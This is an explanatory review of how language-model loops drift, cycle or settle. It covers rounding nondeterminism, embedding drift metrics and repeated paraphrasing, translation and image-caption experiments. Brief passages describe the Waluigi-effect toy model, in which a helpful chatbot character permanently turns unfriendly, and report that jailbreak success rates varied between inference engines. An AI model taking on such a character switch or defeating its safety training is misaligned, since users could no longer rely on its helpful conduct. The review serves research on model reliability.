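A distribution that a loop reaches only after a very long time may also reveal little about ordinary use. Suppose a loop produces either varied or repetitive text. At each step, varied text has a 0.5% chance of becoming repetitive, and repetitive text has a 0.01% chance of becoming varied again. In the stationary distribution, the text is repetitive 98% of the time. But a 20-step conversation that starts with varied text has less than a 10% chance of becoming repetitive at any point.

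### Certain repetition and temporary traps

Two results hold for such loops whatever the model has learned, and they limit what an experiment can show.

Only finitely many texts fit into the window, so a loop without sampling or any other source of chance must eventually return to an earlier text, and from then on it goes through the same texts in the same order. A greedy loop is therefore expected to end in a cycle, but how soon it does so and how short the cycle is can be informative. For comparison, if a fixed rule assigned each of N texts a random successor, a loop would take about 1.25·√N steps on average to reach its first repeat. For a sentence with 10,000 acceptable paraphrases, that is about 125 steps, so a paraphrasing loop that starts to alternate within 15 steps has some tendency that needs explaining. A loop that appends every output cannot repeat a state until its window is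 full, because until then every text is longer than the last.

With sampling, no trap is permanent as long as every token has some probability, and the softmax formula never gives a probability of exactly zero. Nardo therefore defines traps as states that the loop is unlikely to leave. The simplest is a window of 2,048 zeros. The model almost certainly adds another zero and the software deletes the oldest one, so the new input is identical to the old. A person who had seen 5,000 zeros might expect a change, but the model's input contains only the last 2,048. A text that repeats "the dog and" moves through a cycle of three windows. Nardo also counts random strings of 0 and 1 as traps, because they keep looking similar even though they never repeat exactly.

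The argument depends on the limited window. Suppose a loop kept its entire history and its chance of escaping from a pattern was 1/n² at step n, starting with n = 2. The chance that it never escapes would be exactly one half, even though escape is possible at every step. This can't happen with a limited window, which has only finitely many possible contents, so the chance of escape cannot fall below some fixed positive value. If that value is one in a million, the loop is certain to escape eventually and takes at most a million steps on average.

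Real services can break these conditions. The system can never leave a trap at zero temperature, or when the software discards the least likely tokens before it draws one, which is a common setting. Most chats also end long before a rare escape becomes likely.

A limited window can also make an unwanted change certain. Nardo conjectured that a chatbot playing a helpful character may turn into its opposite and stay that way, and called this the Waluigi effect after a Nintendo villain. In Nardo's toy model, a good character writes only friendly tokens, while a bad one starts with friendly tokens but writes only unfriendly ones after the first. The chatbot estimates which character is speaking from the text in its window. Suppose it starts from even odds and the bad character has a 10% chance at each step of writing its first unfriendly token. With unlimited memory, half of all runs would stay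 friendly forever. With a window of 10 tokens, the chance of an unfriendly token never falls below 2.6% per step, so every run eventually turns unfriendly. A window of 50 lowers that minimum to about 1 in 1,950.

A longer window therefore delays the change. Nardo expects it also to make the new state harder to leave, because the window then contains more evidence for the bad character. The change is permanent in the toy model only because Nardo assumes that the bad character never writes another friendly token. Under softmax, the change would be temporary.

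### Whether to study the model or its trajectories

An obvious objection to semiotic physics is that researchers who want to understand AI should look inside the model rather than treat it as a black box and follow its outputs. The objection rests on a difference from physics, where a fairly short equation acts on an enormous state, so the interesting complexity appears as the process runs. A language model applies a complex rule to a small state. By Nardo's count, a full GPT-3 context window fits into a 31-kilobyte file, whereas the model has 175 billion weights. Jan K concedes in a footnote that the model's transition rule is probably far more complex than that of physics.

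Nardo separates "Static GPT", which assigns probabilities to the next token, from "Dynamic GPT", the process that results from adding tokens and deleting old ones. Static GPT does a limited amount of computation in each pass, while Dynamic GPT, which is what people talk to, can in practice compute almost anything. Fully understanding the weights would not automatically make the process predictable, because simple rules can have complicated results. Nardo compares this to the chess program Stockfish. Everything Stockfish does depends on the processor that runs it, but few people would study the processor to learn how Stockfish plays chess.

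The comparison also supports the objection. All of Stockfish's chess knowledge is in the program, which is part of the computer's state, and none is in the processor, whereas most of a language model's knowledge is in its weights. Nardo's analogy fits better when the text contains instructions, plans and partial results that later steps depend on, as it increasingly does in systems that reason at length or work as agents, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

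The objection is right that watching a loop is a poor way to learn how a model does arithmetic or stores facts, and Jan K admits that a phrase like "attractor landscape" explains nothing without a theory behind it. But prediction does not always require an explanation. Two measured rates were enough to predict what the document-revising systems would do over 100 steps, without any knowledge of how those systems find errors. Only testing can show whether a few such numbers can describe a real language-model loop. *A note on semiotic physics* claims only that observing outputs complements the study of a model's structure and training, which is reasonable.

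### Where the predictions differ

The two sides disagree about how much testers can infer from calls that start with ordinary, human-written inputs.

The loop view leads us to expect that a system with fewer errors in one call will sometimes do worse over many, whereas it should usually do better if single-call tests are a good guide. Take system B, with b = 0.01 and a = 0.99, and a new system C, with b = 0.02 and a = 0.5. C introduces errors into correct documents twice as often as B, yet after 100 steps only 4% of its documents contain an error, compared with 63% of B's.

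Comparing two update rules gives a sharper test. Suppose one loop replaces its starting text with the model's output, and another appends the output to that text. If both loops start from the same text, the model's first input is identical, so no test of the first call can distinguish them. Any later difference in their behaviour must come from what the software feeds back.

Researchers can also take a thirty-turn conversation, replace the model's replies with human-written ones of similar length and content, and compare what the model writes next in each version. The swap should change little if only the length and topic of the history matter. But if the model's habits reinforce themselves, its next reply should show them more strongly after its own replies than after the human-written ones.

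Testing whole conversations removes much of the disagreement, but only up to the longest length tested. In the linear loop with b = 0.1 and a = 0.8, the displacement is 0.5 after both 30 and 300 steps. With a = 0.99, it is 2.6 after 30 steps and 9.5 after 300. Very short tests are even less informative. After two steps, a loop that will level off at 0.5 has reached 0.18 and a loop that will grow without limit has reached 0.21, and random variation between runs could easily hide that difference.

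## Whether the same input gives the same output, and how drift is measured

Deployed AI services can return different replies to identical inputs even at temperature 0, where the software does no sampling. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's programs varied less at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, but still varied. At the time, some people suspected rounding errors or unreliable graphics chips, while others suspected the design of models that send different requests through different parts of the network.

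### Rounding and batch size

A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after every calculation, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use. The next number above 1 in this format is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. A 32-bit format gives the same total in both orders.

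A language model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms, which graphics chips split into parts and add in parallel. Yuan and colleagues, like many engineers, attribute changes in the order of addition to how these parallel calculations are scheduled. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. The article reports that multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time.

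A running service processes requests together in batches, and the size of these batches varies. With a small batch, the software may split each sum among more of the chip's processors to keep them all busy, which changes the order of addition. The reply a user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though none of their text enters the user's context.

The server as a whole is still deterministic, because the same complete set of requests always gives the same replies. If we write the reply to context x with random number u as y = F(x, u), the batch size b is a third input, so y = F(x, u, b). F is fixed, but the user cannot see or choose b.

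Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other 8.

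The company then rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. After this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, although it comes from one prompt and one model. The change also slows responses. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

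### How much rounding matters

At temperature 0, a rounding error changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. On a different hardware set-up, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked "have" instead, and the rest of the reply continued from that word.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these shifts by running the same questions 50 times, alongside varying numbers of other questions, on four models of 8 to 12 billion weights. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% moved by as much as 5 percentage points. The shifts were largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

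The softmax formula explains why. With only two tokens, the first one's probability is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

where g is its lead in score over the other. A small change in g changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. Adding 0.1 to g raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but it raises 0.99 only to 0.991.

Rounding also affects sampled text, as Fu and colleagues expect, but usually not by much. Suppose rounding moves the probability of "cat" in the toy model from 0.66 to 0.67. The same random number then gives a different word only if it falls between the two, which happens once in 100 draws. In ordinary use, the random numbers differ from run to run anyway.

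Longer replies are more likely to contain at least one switched token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of switching, about 10% of 100-token replies and 63% of 1,000-token replies will contain a switch. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer should therefore vary more. Yuan and colleagues found this when they ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points in bfloat16, compared with 1.7 for a non-reasoning model of similar size. With 32-bit arithmetic, both figures were practically zero.

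The small size of AIME 2024 inflates the figure of 9.2 points, since the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.0 point. But many published comparisons between models use one run of a small test, where a rounding error can determine which model ranks first. Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging many sampled runs or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature 0.

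The software that runs the model, called an inference engine, can make a larger difference than the batch. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five inference engines with a reference program at temperature 0, on the same type of chip and with one request at a time. A reasoning model with 7 billion weights solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with the Ollama engine.

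Rounding caused only some of the differences, and Pape and colleagues trace others to default settings that alter token scores before the software picks a token. An engine's score usually stayed the same over 12 repeated runs. Judged by score, each combination of model and engine therefore behaved much like a fixed function, but the function differed between combinations. A developer who tests a model with one engine and releases it with another has tested a different system from the one released. For one model, the success rate of prompts designed to defeat its safety training differed by 8.9 points between engines.

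### Whether the noise is chaos

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a letter on artificial life, that the chaotic dynamics of deep networks amplify rounding noise until each run becomes unrepeatable. They suggest that this might bring language models closer to the autonomy of living things, and that complete determinism may be impractical for the most advanced models. They offer no new measurements.

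The letter proposes a test in which randomness counts as constructive only if removing it would affect how the system behaves. The corrected operations from Thinking Machines make this test possible, since they removed the rounding noise from a model with 235 billion weights. If the model answers as well without the noise as with it, the noise isn't constructive by the letter's standard. The result also weakens the claim about practicality, because the main drawback was slower replies.

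*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened after extremely small changes to the numbers that represent a model's input. Most changes had no effect on the model's internal result, but a few made it jump. The paper calls this region chaotic because the jumps were enormous relative to the changes that caused them. They were still small in absolute terms, and the largest total change listed for either of the two models was about 0.015.

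They also adjusted the input "The capital of France is" until two possible next tokens were almost exactly tied. Changes of at most one part in 100 million then flipped the choice erratically, and about 16% of neighbouring test points gave different tokens. This shows how irregular the boundary between two tokens can be, but the researchers created the near-tie deliberately. The test also covered only a single pass through the network, whereas chaos in a dynamical system means that differences grow as the loop repeats.

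In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, a single-author preprint, Jones (2026) measured how small differences grow in a feedback loop. The software averages the internal representations of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one token, and feeds the average back after a fixed prompt. The state is therefore a list of numbers that can change by tiny amounts. Depending on the temperature and on a constant offset that Jones added inside the network, the loop either repeated a short text or behaved chaotically, with a positive Lyapunov exponent.

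Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice with 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the software grouped them into batches. The most likely tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but in only 7 of the repeating ones. When the grouping stayed the same, both runs matched exactly in every case.

The formula for the Lyapunov exponent gives the timing. If two runs start a relative distance d(0) apart and the exponent is λ, they reach a distance of 1% after about

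ln(0.01/d(0)) / λ

steps. For a rounding difference of 10^−15 and an exponent of 0.1, this is about 300 steps. In Jones's chaotic loops, the actual separation came close to the step that the formula gives. In bfloat16, a single rounding can change a number by 0.4%, and nearly all loops separated within a step or two, including the repeating ones.

Jones acknowledges that an ordinary chat behaves differently. The software picks one token at each step and discards the other probabilities, so two runs that pick the same token continue with exactly the same text. The text stays identical, as it did for 102 tokens in the Feynman replies, until two tokens are almost equally probable and the runs pick different ones. What happens next depends on how the model responds to two slightly different texts, which rounding experiments do not measure. "Amplified chaos" therefore fairly describes some of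 Jones's loops, but nobody has yet shown that it describes ordinary conversation.

### When the weights change

Even if a model behaves as a fixed function, its provider can change it without renaming the product. The company behind ChatGPT, for example, can install new weights or run the same weights at lower precision. Fu and colleagues mention a method for auditing services by comparing outputs to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper version.

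A single changed reply is poor evidence of such a substitution, since one unchanged model gave 80 different replies to the question about Feynman. An auditor therefore has to compare rates. Suppose a service answers 80% of 500 random questions correctly in March and 75% of another 500 in June. This difference is just short of statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 2,000 questions each time, the same difference would be significant.

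A model update can also look like drift in a loop. If an agent's reports become more cautious over a month, the cause may be its accumulated history or an update the company made in the third week. Researchers can separate the two by sending the agent's first request to the service every day with an empty history. If the replies to this request also become more cautious, the history can't be the whole explanation. Experiments on downloaded weights avoid the problem if the engine and its settings stay the same.

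### Measuring drift with embeddings

Drift has to be measured against a reference, and the choice of reference determines what the measurement shows. Comparing each text with the one before it shows how fast the loop's output is changing. Comparing it with the starting text shows how much the output has changed in total, which can be a lot even when the loop has almost stopped changing. Comparing it with an undisturbed run of the same length shows whether the researcher's intervention had an effect.

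Researchers usually compare the meaning of texts using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. If the embeddings are treated as arrows of length 1, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Raw cosines tend to crowd together at high values, even for unrelated texts. Tacheny therefore converts them with a rising curve fitted to human ratings of sentence pairs. If e(t) is the embedding after step t and s is the converted similarity, his two basic measures are

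local similarity = s(e(t), e(t−1))

global similarity = s(e(t), e(0))

He calls them local and global drift, although a high value means little drift. The next table applies them to two invented loops, using plain cosines. Each embedding in these loops has only two numbers, so an angle describes each text completely.

| Step | Loop P, angle | P, local | P, global | Loop Q, angle | Q, local | Q, global |
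|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | – | 1.00 | 0° | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 15° | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 50° | 0.94 | 0.64 | 30° | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 60° | 0.98 | 0.50 | 45° | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 65° | 1.00 | 0.42 | 60° | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 60° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 75° | 0.97 | 0.26 |

After four steps, loop P is further from its starting text than loop Q is, but P has nearly stopped changing, while Q still moves 15 degrees per step. Someone who looked only at the global similarity after step 4 would wrongly conclude that P is the less stable loop.

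Tacheny's third measure, dispersion, describes how widely a group of texts is spread. The centre c is the average of their embeddings, rescaled to length 1, and

dispersion = the largest value of 1 − s(e, c) in the group

For steps 3 to 5, the dispersion is about 0.002 in P and 0.034 in Q.

Tacheny counts a stretch of the run as a cluster if each text has a similarity of at least λ to the one before (λ here is a threshold, not a Lyapunov exponent) and the dispersion of the whole stretch stays below ρ. The cluster ends when more than κ texts in a row break either rule. He sets λ to 0.8 and κ to 2, and tries 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for ρ. A cluster's persistence is the number of steps it lasts. He calls its centre an attractor.

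The name "attractor" overstates what the method detects. With ρ = 0.2, the first five texts of loop Q form a cluster because their dispersion is only 0.13. If Q kept turning at the same rate, the method would report a series of clusters, each with its own "attractor", even though the loop never slowed down or turned back. The number of clusters also depends on the settings. In Tacheny's own paraphrasing run, it fell from five to one as ρ rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

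Tacheny argues that his classification would stay the same under any change of scale that keeps the similarities in the same order. This is true only if the thresholds change with the scale. Squaring all the similarities while keeping λ at 0.8 would lower P's first step from 0.87 to 0.75, which would break the rule.

Kaplanski uses a stricter standard, calling a region "attractor-like" only if it passes at least three of four checks. One check is that runs return to the region or stay in it more than a comparison set does. Another is that the pattern of returns holds up with a different embedding model. A steadily moving loop like Q would fail a check for returns. Even so, Kaplanski presents his regions as patterns in the measurements rather than as proof of attractors inside the model.

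### The stochastic floor

When a researcher disturbs a loop and it ends somewhere else, random sampling alone might explain the change. To measure how often sampling changes the ending, Kaplanski ran pairs of loops from the same prompt without disturbing either one. In his main "append" experiments, each 30 steps long, the two runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. He calls this rate the stochastic floor.

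If disturbed runs end in a different cluster 50% of the time, the excess over the 35% floor is only 15 percentage points. With 100 runs in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that excess is about 1 to 29 points, so it would be hard to distinguish a negligible effect from a large one.

The 35% figure is specific to one set-up and a small model, and it depends on how finely the researcher divides the texts into clusters. If where two runs ended no longer depended on their shared start, they would end in different clusters 50% of the time with two equally common clusters and 90% of the time with ten. Each experiment therefore needs its own floor, measured with the same model, run length and clusters. This includes experiments at temperature 0, because rounding can still make runs diverge.

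Experiments also need to control for the update rule. When Kaplanski disturbed "replace" loops by overwriting the model's output, nearly all of them ended in a different cluster, which made the loops look extremely fragile. To find out how much of this came from the overwriting itself, he let the model read the same text during one call while the software still kept the model's output as the next state. Only 12% to 32% of the loops then ended in a different cluster. The choice of method made much less difference in "append" loops.

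Most of the apparent fragility thus came from the update rule. The remaining 12% to 32% may include ordinary random variation. Subtracting the 35% floor from these figures would be wrong, because that floor comes from "append" loops, and "replace" loops may have a different one.

The result also depends on when drift is measured. Two of Kaplanski's conditions differed by 14 percentage points at the end of the normal 30 steps. When he continued the runs for another 50 steps, the difference shrank to 4 points, which chance could explain. A difference measured at a single step can therefore be temporary. The amount of text measured also matters. His main measure covers the last 4,000 characters, or roughly the last six or seven outputs, so a change confined to the final output hardly shows.

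### What embedding distance misses

Embeddings mainly reflect a text's topic and style. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" differ in two digits and are likely to have very similar embeddings, but at most one of them is true. In a long report, one wrong dose or missing "not" changes an even smaller share of the text. A loop can therefore stay in a tight cluster while repeating a serious error. Kaplanski says that he measures stability, not correctness, and that a false claim fixed in a loop counts as stable.

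Embedding distance can also overstate drift. If a loop turns a paragraph into a numbered list, the embedding may change a lot even though every fact survives. Exact comparison is stricter still, since it counts "Queens, New York" and "New York City" as different answers even though Queens is part of New York City. The 80 distinct replies about Feynman show that the text was not repeatable, but some of them may have given the same account of his life.

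Average scores can hide other changes, because two systems can score the same and still fail on different people's questions. Pape and colleagues compared the answers of different engines question by question and often found more disagreement than the overall scores suggested. For the 7-billion-weight model, Ollama scored 16.6 points below the reference program but answered 27% of the questions differently.

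To measure accuracy in a rewriting loop, researchers could list 20 facts in the original and count after each step how many the text still states correctly, how many it has dropped and how many it has changed. A summary that keeps 12 facts and drops 8 has lost detail, but one that keeps 19 and reverses the last may be dangerous, even though its embedding could easily be closer to the original. To measure flattery or caution, they would need human raters or another model with written criteria, and that model would make errors of its own.

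Agreement between runs cannot replace such checks. Some methods for detecting false statements work by asking a model the same question several times and treating disagreement as a warning. Kaplanski notes that these methods also need a stochastic floor, since sampling alone makes replies differ. These methods also miss errors the model repeats every time. With the corrected arithmetic from Thinking Machines, a model that gave the wrong birthplace for Feynman at temperature 0 would give it in all 1,000 replies.

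## What happens when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output

In a "replace" loop, each call to the model receives only the latest version of the output. Researchers have run these loops on sentences, news stories, images and computer programs, mostly with small or older models. They want to know whether a loop settles on one version, cycles among a few or keeps producing new ones, and whether the outcome depends on the model or the instruction.

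### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang and colleagues had eight models paraphrase about 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The models ranged from open models with 7 billion weights to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of them did the same with 400 Chinese sentences. In each round, the software generated ten candidates and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

The researchers compared texts by edit distance d, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another and scales the count so that 0 means identical. If T(i) is the text after round i, their score for a two-step cycle is

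τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

The score, τ, is 1 if every text is identical to the one two rounds earlier. It was 0.86 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. A loop that had stopped changing would also score 1, so a high τ alone is not proof that a loop cycles. But Wang and colleagues also compared every round with every other, and found that the even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the odd-numbered ones, while the two groups differed.

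One of their chains starts with a person's paragraph in praise of Australia. The table follows four of its phrases:

| Round | Workers get | A "fair go" means a chance to | Landscapes | Closing verdict on Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | an honest day's pay | prove themselves | spectacular | the best country in the world |
| 1 | fair compensation | demonstrate their abilities | stunning | the best country in the world |
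| 2 | fair pay | showcase their talents | breathtaking | the best place in the world |
| 3 | fair compensation | demonstrate their abilities | stunning | one of the finest places in the world |
| 4 | fair pay | showcase their talents | breathtaking | one of the most exceptional places in the world |
| 5 | fair compensation | demonstrate their abilities | stunning | one of the most remarkable places in the world |
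| 6 | fair pay | showcase their talents | breathtaking | one of the most extraordinary places in the world |
| 7 | fair compensation | demonstrate their abilities | stunning | one of the most remarkable places on Earth |

From round 1 on, the three middle columns alternate, and the paragraph's first sentence is the same in rounds 5 and 7. The verdict weakens from "the best country" to "one of the finest places" by round 3, and the stronger claim does not come back. The original also says that goods from all over the world are *made* in Australia, but every version from round 1 on says or implies that they are on sale there. No later call could correct this, because none of them received the original. Because τ measures only the wording, which cycles, it does not detect this drift in meaning.

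### Why the versions alternate

Wang and colleagues explain the cycle by pointing out that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. They measured how predictable each version was from the one before it and from the one after it. Predictability rose in both directions over the rounds, until the model could go back to the earlier version about as easily as forward to the next.

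A simple example shows how repeated rewriting can produce a cycle. Suppose a sentence has four possible wordings, which a model ranks A, B, C, D, and the model always picks the highest-ranked wording that differs from its input. Starting from D, it produces A, B, A, B and so on. If it must also avoid the wording before its input, the cycle becomes A, B, C. Wang and colleagues saw the same change from a two-step to a three-step cycle in their experiments when they showed the model the two latest versions and asked for one that differed from both.

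The researchers tried several other ways to break the cycle, but it persisted when they switched at random among four wordings of the instruction, when they alternated among four models, and when they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5. Its persistence across a change of model suggests that these models tend towards similar wordings. A longer instruction asking for varied vocabulary and grammar lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67. In another test, they altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

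Choosing one of the ten candidates at random, rather than the most probable one, also weakened the cycle, with little loss of meaning. Part of the regularity therefore came from the software's selection rule. Most chat services sample a single reply, so their cycles may be weaker than those measured in the published scores.

Other tasks gave similar scores, including 0.86 for polishing a text and 0.87 for translating it between English and Chinese. But in the translation test, the software alternated between two opposite instructions, which creates a two-step pattern even if the model has no bias toward particular outputs.

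### One model under two instructions

Tacheny tested two instructions on the same model, deepseek-r1:8b, which has 8 billion weights. He set the temperature to 0.8 and started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its exact meaning. The other was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. He reports one run of 50 steps for each.

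In the fluency run, the similarity between successive versions stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and the similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. Tacheny calls this loop contractive, by which he means that it stays in one region. The rewriting did not preserve the meaning exactly. In the final version, music connects people across "cultures and time zones" rather than across generations, as in the original.

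In the negation run, the similarity between successive versions was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and Tacheny's method found no clusters. He concludes that this loop explores without limit, but the sentences he prints suggest a more orderly pattern. The text had left music by step 3 and soon turned to the nature of reality, where it stayed. From step 20 to step 50, every even-numbered sentence presents reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic ("chaos reigns supreme" at step 48), and every odd-numbered one presents it as fixed, objective or ordered ("order prevails" at step 49).

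The claims seem to repeat every two steps, while the wording keeps changing. Tacheny's method could not have detected this cycle, because it counts texts as a cluster only if each one resembles the text before it. Even a loop that alternated forever between the same two opposite sentences would have no clusters by this definition.

The experiment shows that changing the instruction can change the outcome of a loop while the model stays the same. With only one model and one run per instruction, it cannot show how often either outcome would occur or whether another model would behave the same way.

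### Unequal pull on different properties

An earlier study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), used many more runs. It tested six models, the largest being Llama 3 70B and the newest GPT-4o-mini. Each model received 20 human-written texts and three tasks: rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it and continuing it. Five runs of each combination produced 1,800 chains of 50 rounds. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty, with difficulty estimated as the years of schooling a reader needs.

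To find out whether the chains forgot where they started, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores of the first and last texts:

final score = I + s · initial score

This is the linear loop described earlier, with 50 rounds counted as one step. Perez and colleagues call its fixed point, I/(1 − s), the attractor's position and define the attractor's strength as 1 − |s|. For example, if I is 8 and s is 0.2, the position is 10 and the strength is 0.8. After 50 rounds, a text that starts at difficulty 5 ends at 9, and one that starts at 15 ends at 11.

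Toxicity had the strongest attractor, and repeated rewriting quickly brought its score close to zero whatever the starting text. The length, positivity and difficulty of the rewritten texts depended more on the starting text. The direction of change also varied by model, with GPT-3.5 shortening texts on average and GPT-4o-mini lengthening them.

The pull was weakest for rephrasing, stronger for taking inspiration and strongest for continuing. Perez and colleagues attribute this to the greater freedom that some tasks allow. The "replace" rule probably also contributes, because a continuation need not repeat the text it continues, so the second call may contain none of the original.

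The straight-line method can find only one attractor, because a line of this kind has only one fixed point. When the Llama 3 models did the looser tasks, the positivity scores gathered around two separate values. The method still gives one attractor, which may lie between the two values, where few texts end up.

Perez and colleagues also give a case in which testing only a single call would lead someone to choose the more toxic model for a long chain. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first round, but after nine rounds Llama's was much less toxic.

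### Images and captions

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) alternated between two models. Stable Diffusion XL drew an image from a text, LLaVA described the image, and the description became the text for the next image. They ran each of 100 deliberately varied starting texts at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each. In one run, the subject changed from a prime minister reading strategy documents to people reading in a library, and then to a luxurious red room.

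The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, with scenes such as stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". Changing the temperature did not lead to different kinds of scenes. After about 20 rounds, the change per round levelled off at a cosine distance of about 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones, so the descriptions kept varying within a theme.

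The count of 12 groups is less reliable than it seems. K-means clustering puts every item into one of k groups whether or not the items have converged, and k was chosen by a rule of thumb. The same rule gave between 14 and 20 groups when applied to each temperature separately. Pooling the runs cannot make a motif disappear, so the drop to 12 must come partly from the method. The recognisably similar scenes that came from very different starting texts are better evidence for convergence.

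The researchers then tried all 16 combinations of four image generators and four captioning models, with 40 runs each, and again found clusters of similar images. The choice of captioning model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how far descriptions moved per round, and the choice of image generator accounted for 0.2%.

*Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that a similar loop did not tend to converge within 40 rounds. At least one cycle was detected in 95% of the runs, but few runs were still cycling near the end. These results may conflict less than they seem to with those of Hintze and colleagues, who looked for similar scenes at the end of different runs, whereas the 2024 study tested whether individual runs settled down.

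A shorter experiment was inconclusive. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) followed some image loops for five rounds and found that successive images generally had a similarity score above 0.75 from the second round on. The images were therefore changing slowly, but slow change can still produce many different results.

### Evolving programs

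Some AI systems search for better programs by having a model repeatedly alter existing ones and keeping the best. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the selection step and kept every valid alteration, so that any convergence had to come from the alterations themselves. The programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a small language with commands such as "turn left" and "if there is a wall ahead". The researchers counted how many different programs appeared in each 300-step chain of alterations, and how many different "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether a turn is left or right.

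In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran 150 chains, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, it produced fewer than 20 different skeletons. A conventional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code produced about 143 skeletons and 270 programs on average, so far more variety was possible in the language. The comparison somewhat favours the random method, because a random replacement can change much more in one step than a model told to make a small change.

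Gurkan and colleagues then ran four of the instructions 30 times each from the same starting program. On average, "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 269 programs and 140 skeletons, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 52 programs and only 1.7 skeletons. Results for the same instruction varied little between runs, so chance cannot explain the difference. Instructions with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results, which made the effect of wording hard to predict.

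The choice of model mattered about as much. Across seven models given the same four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs sharing a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. The models ranked in largely the same order under each instruction. Each combination had only one run, so the exact gaps between models are uncertain.

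The outcome depends on both the model and the instruction. Tacheny's loops took different courses with the same model, and Gurkan and colleagues' loops did so with the same instruction. A claim that "language models converge" is therefore incomplete without the task, the wording and the model, and a result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

### Translation and the loss of facts

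Text that a model repeatedly rewrites can settle into a stable style after it has lost the original's facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. The experiment used six intermediate languages and 150 documents from each of three collections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked how many of the original's facts each English version still supported.

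Llama repeatedly translated one of the news stories into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver is fined after his load of slabs falls off and wrecks a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds the story is still mostly right. By round 10 a bus has been fined $50,000, so the car's value has become the amount of the fine. By round 50 the bus receives $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it, and by round 100 a small car receives the compensation instead. Each version is plausible, and a reader who saw only the last one would have no reason to doubt it.

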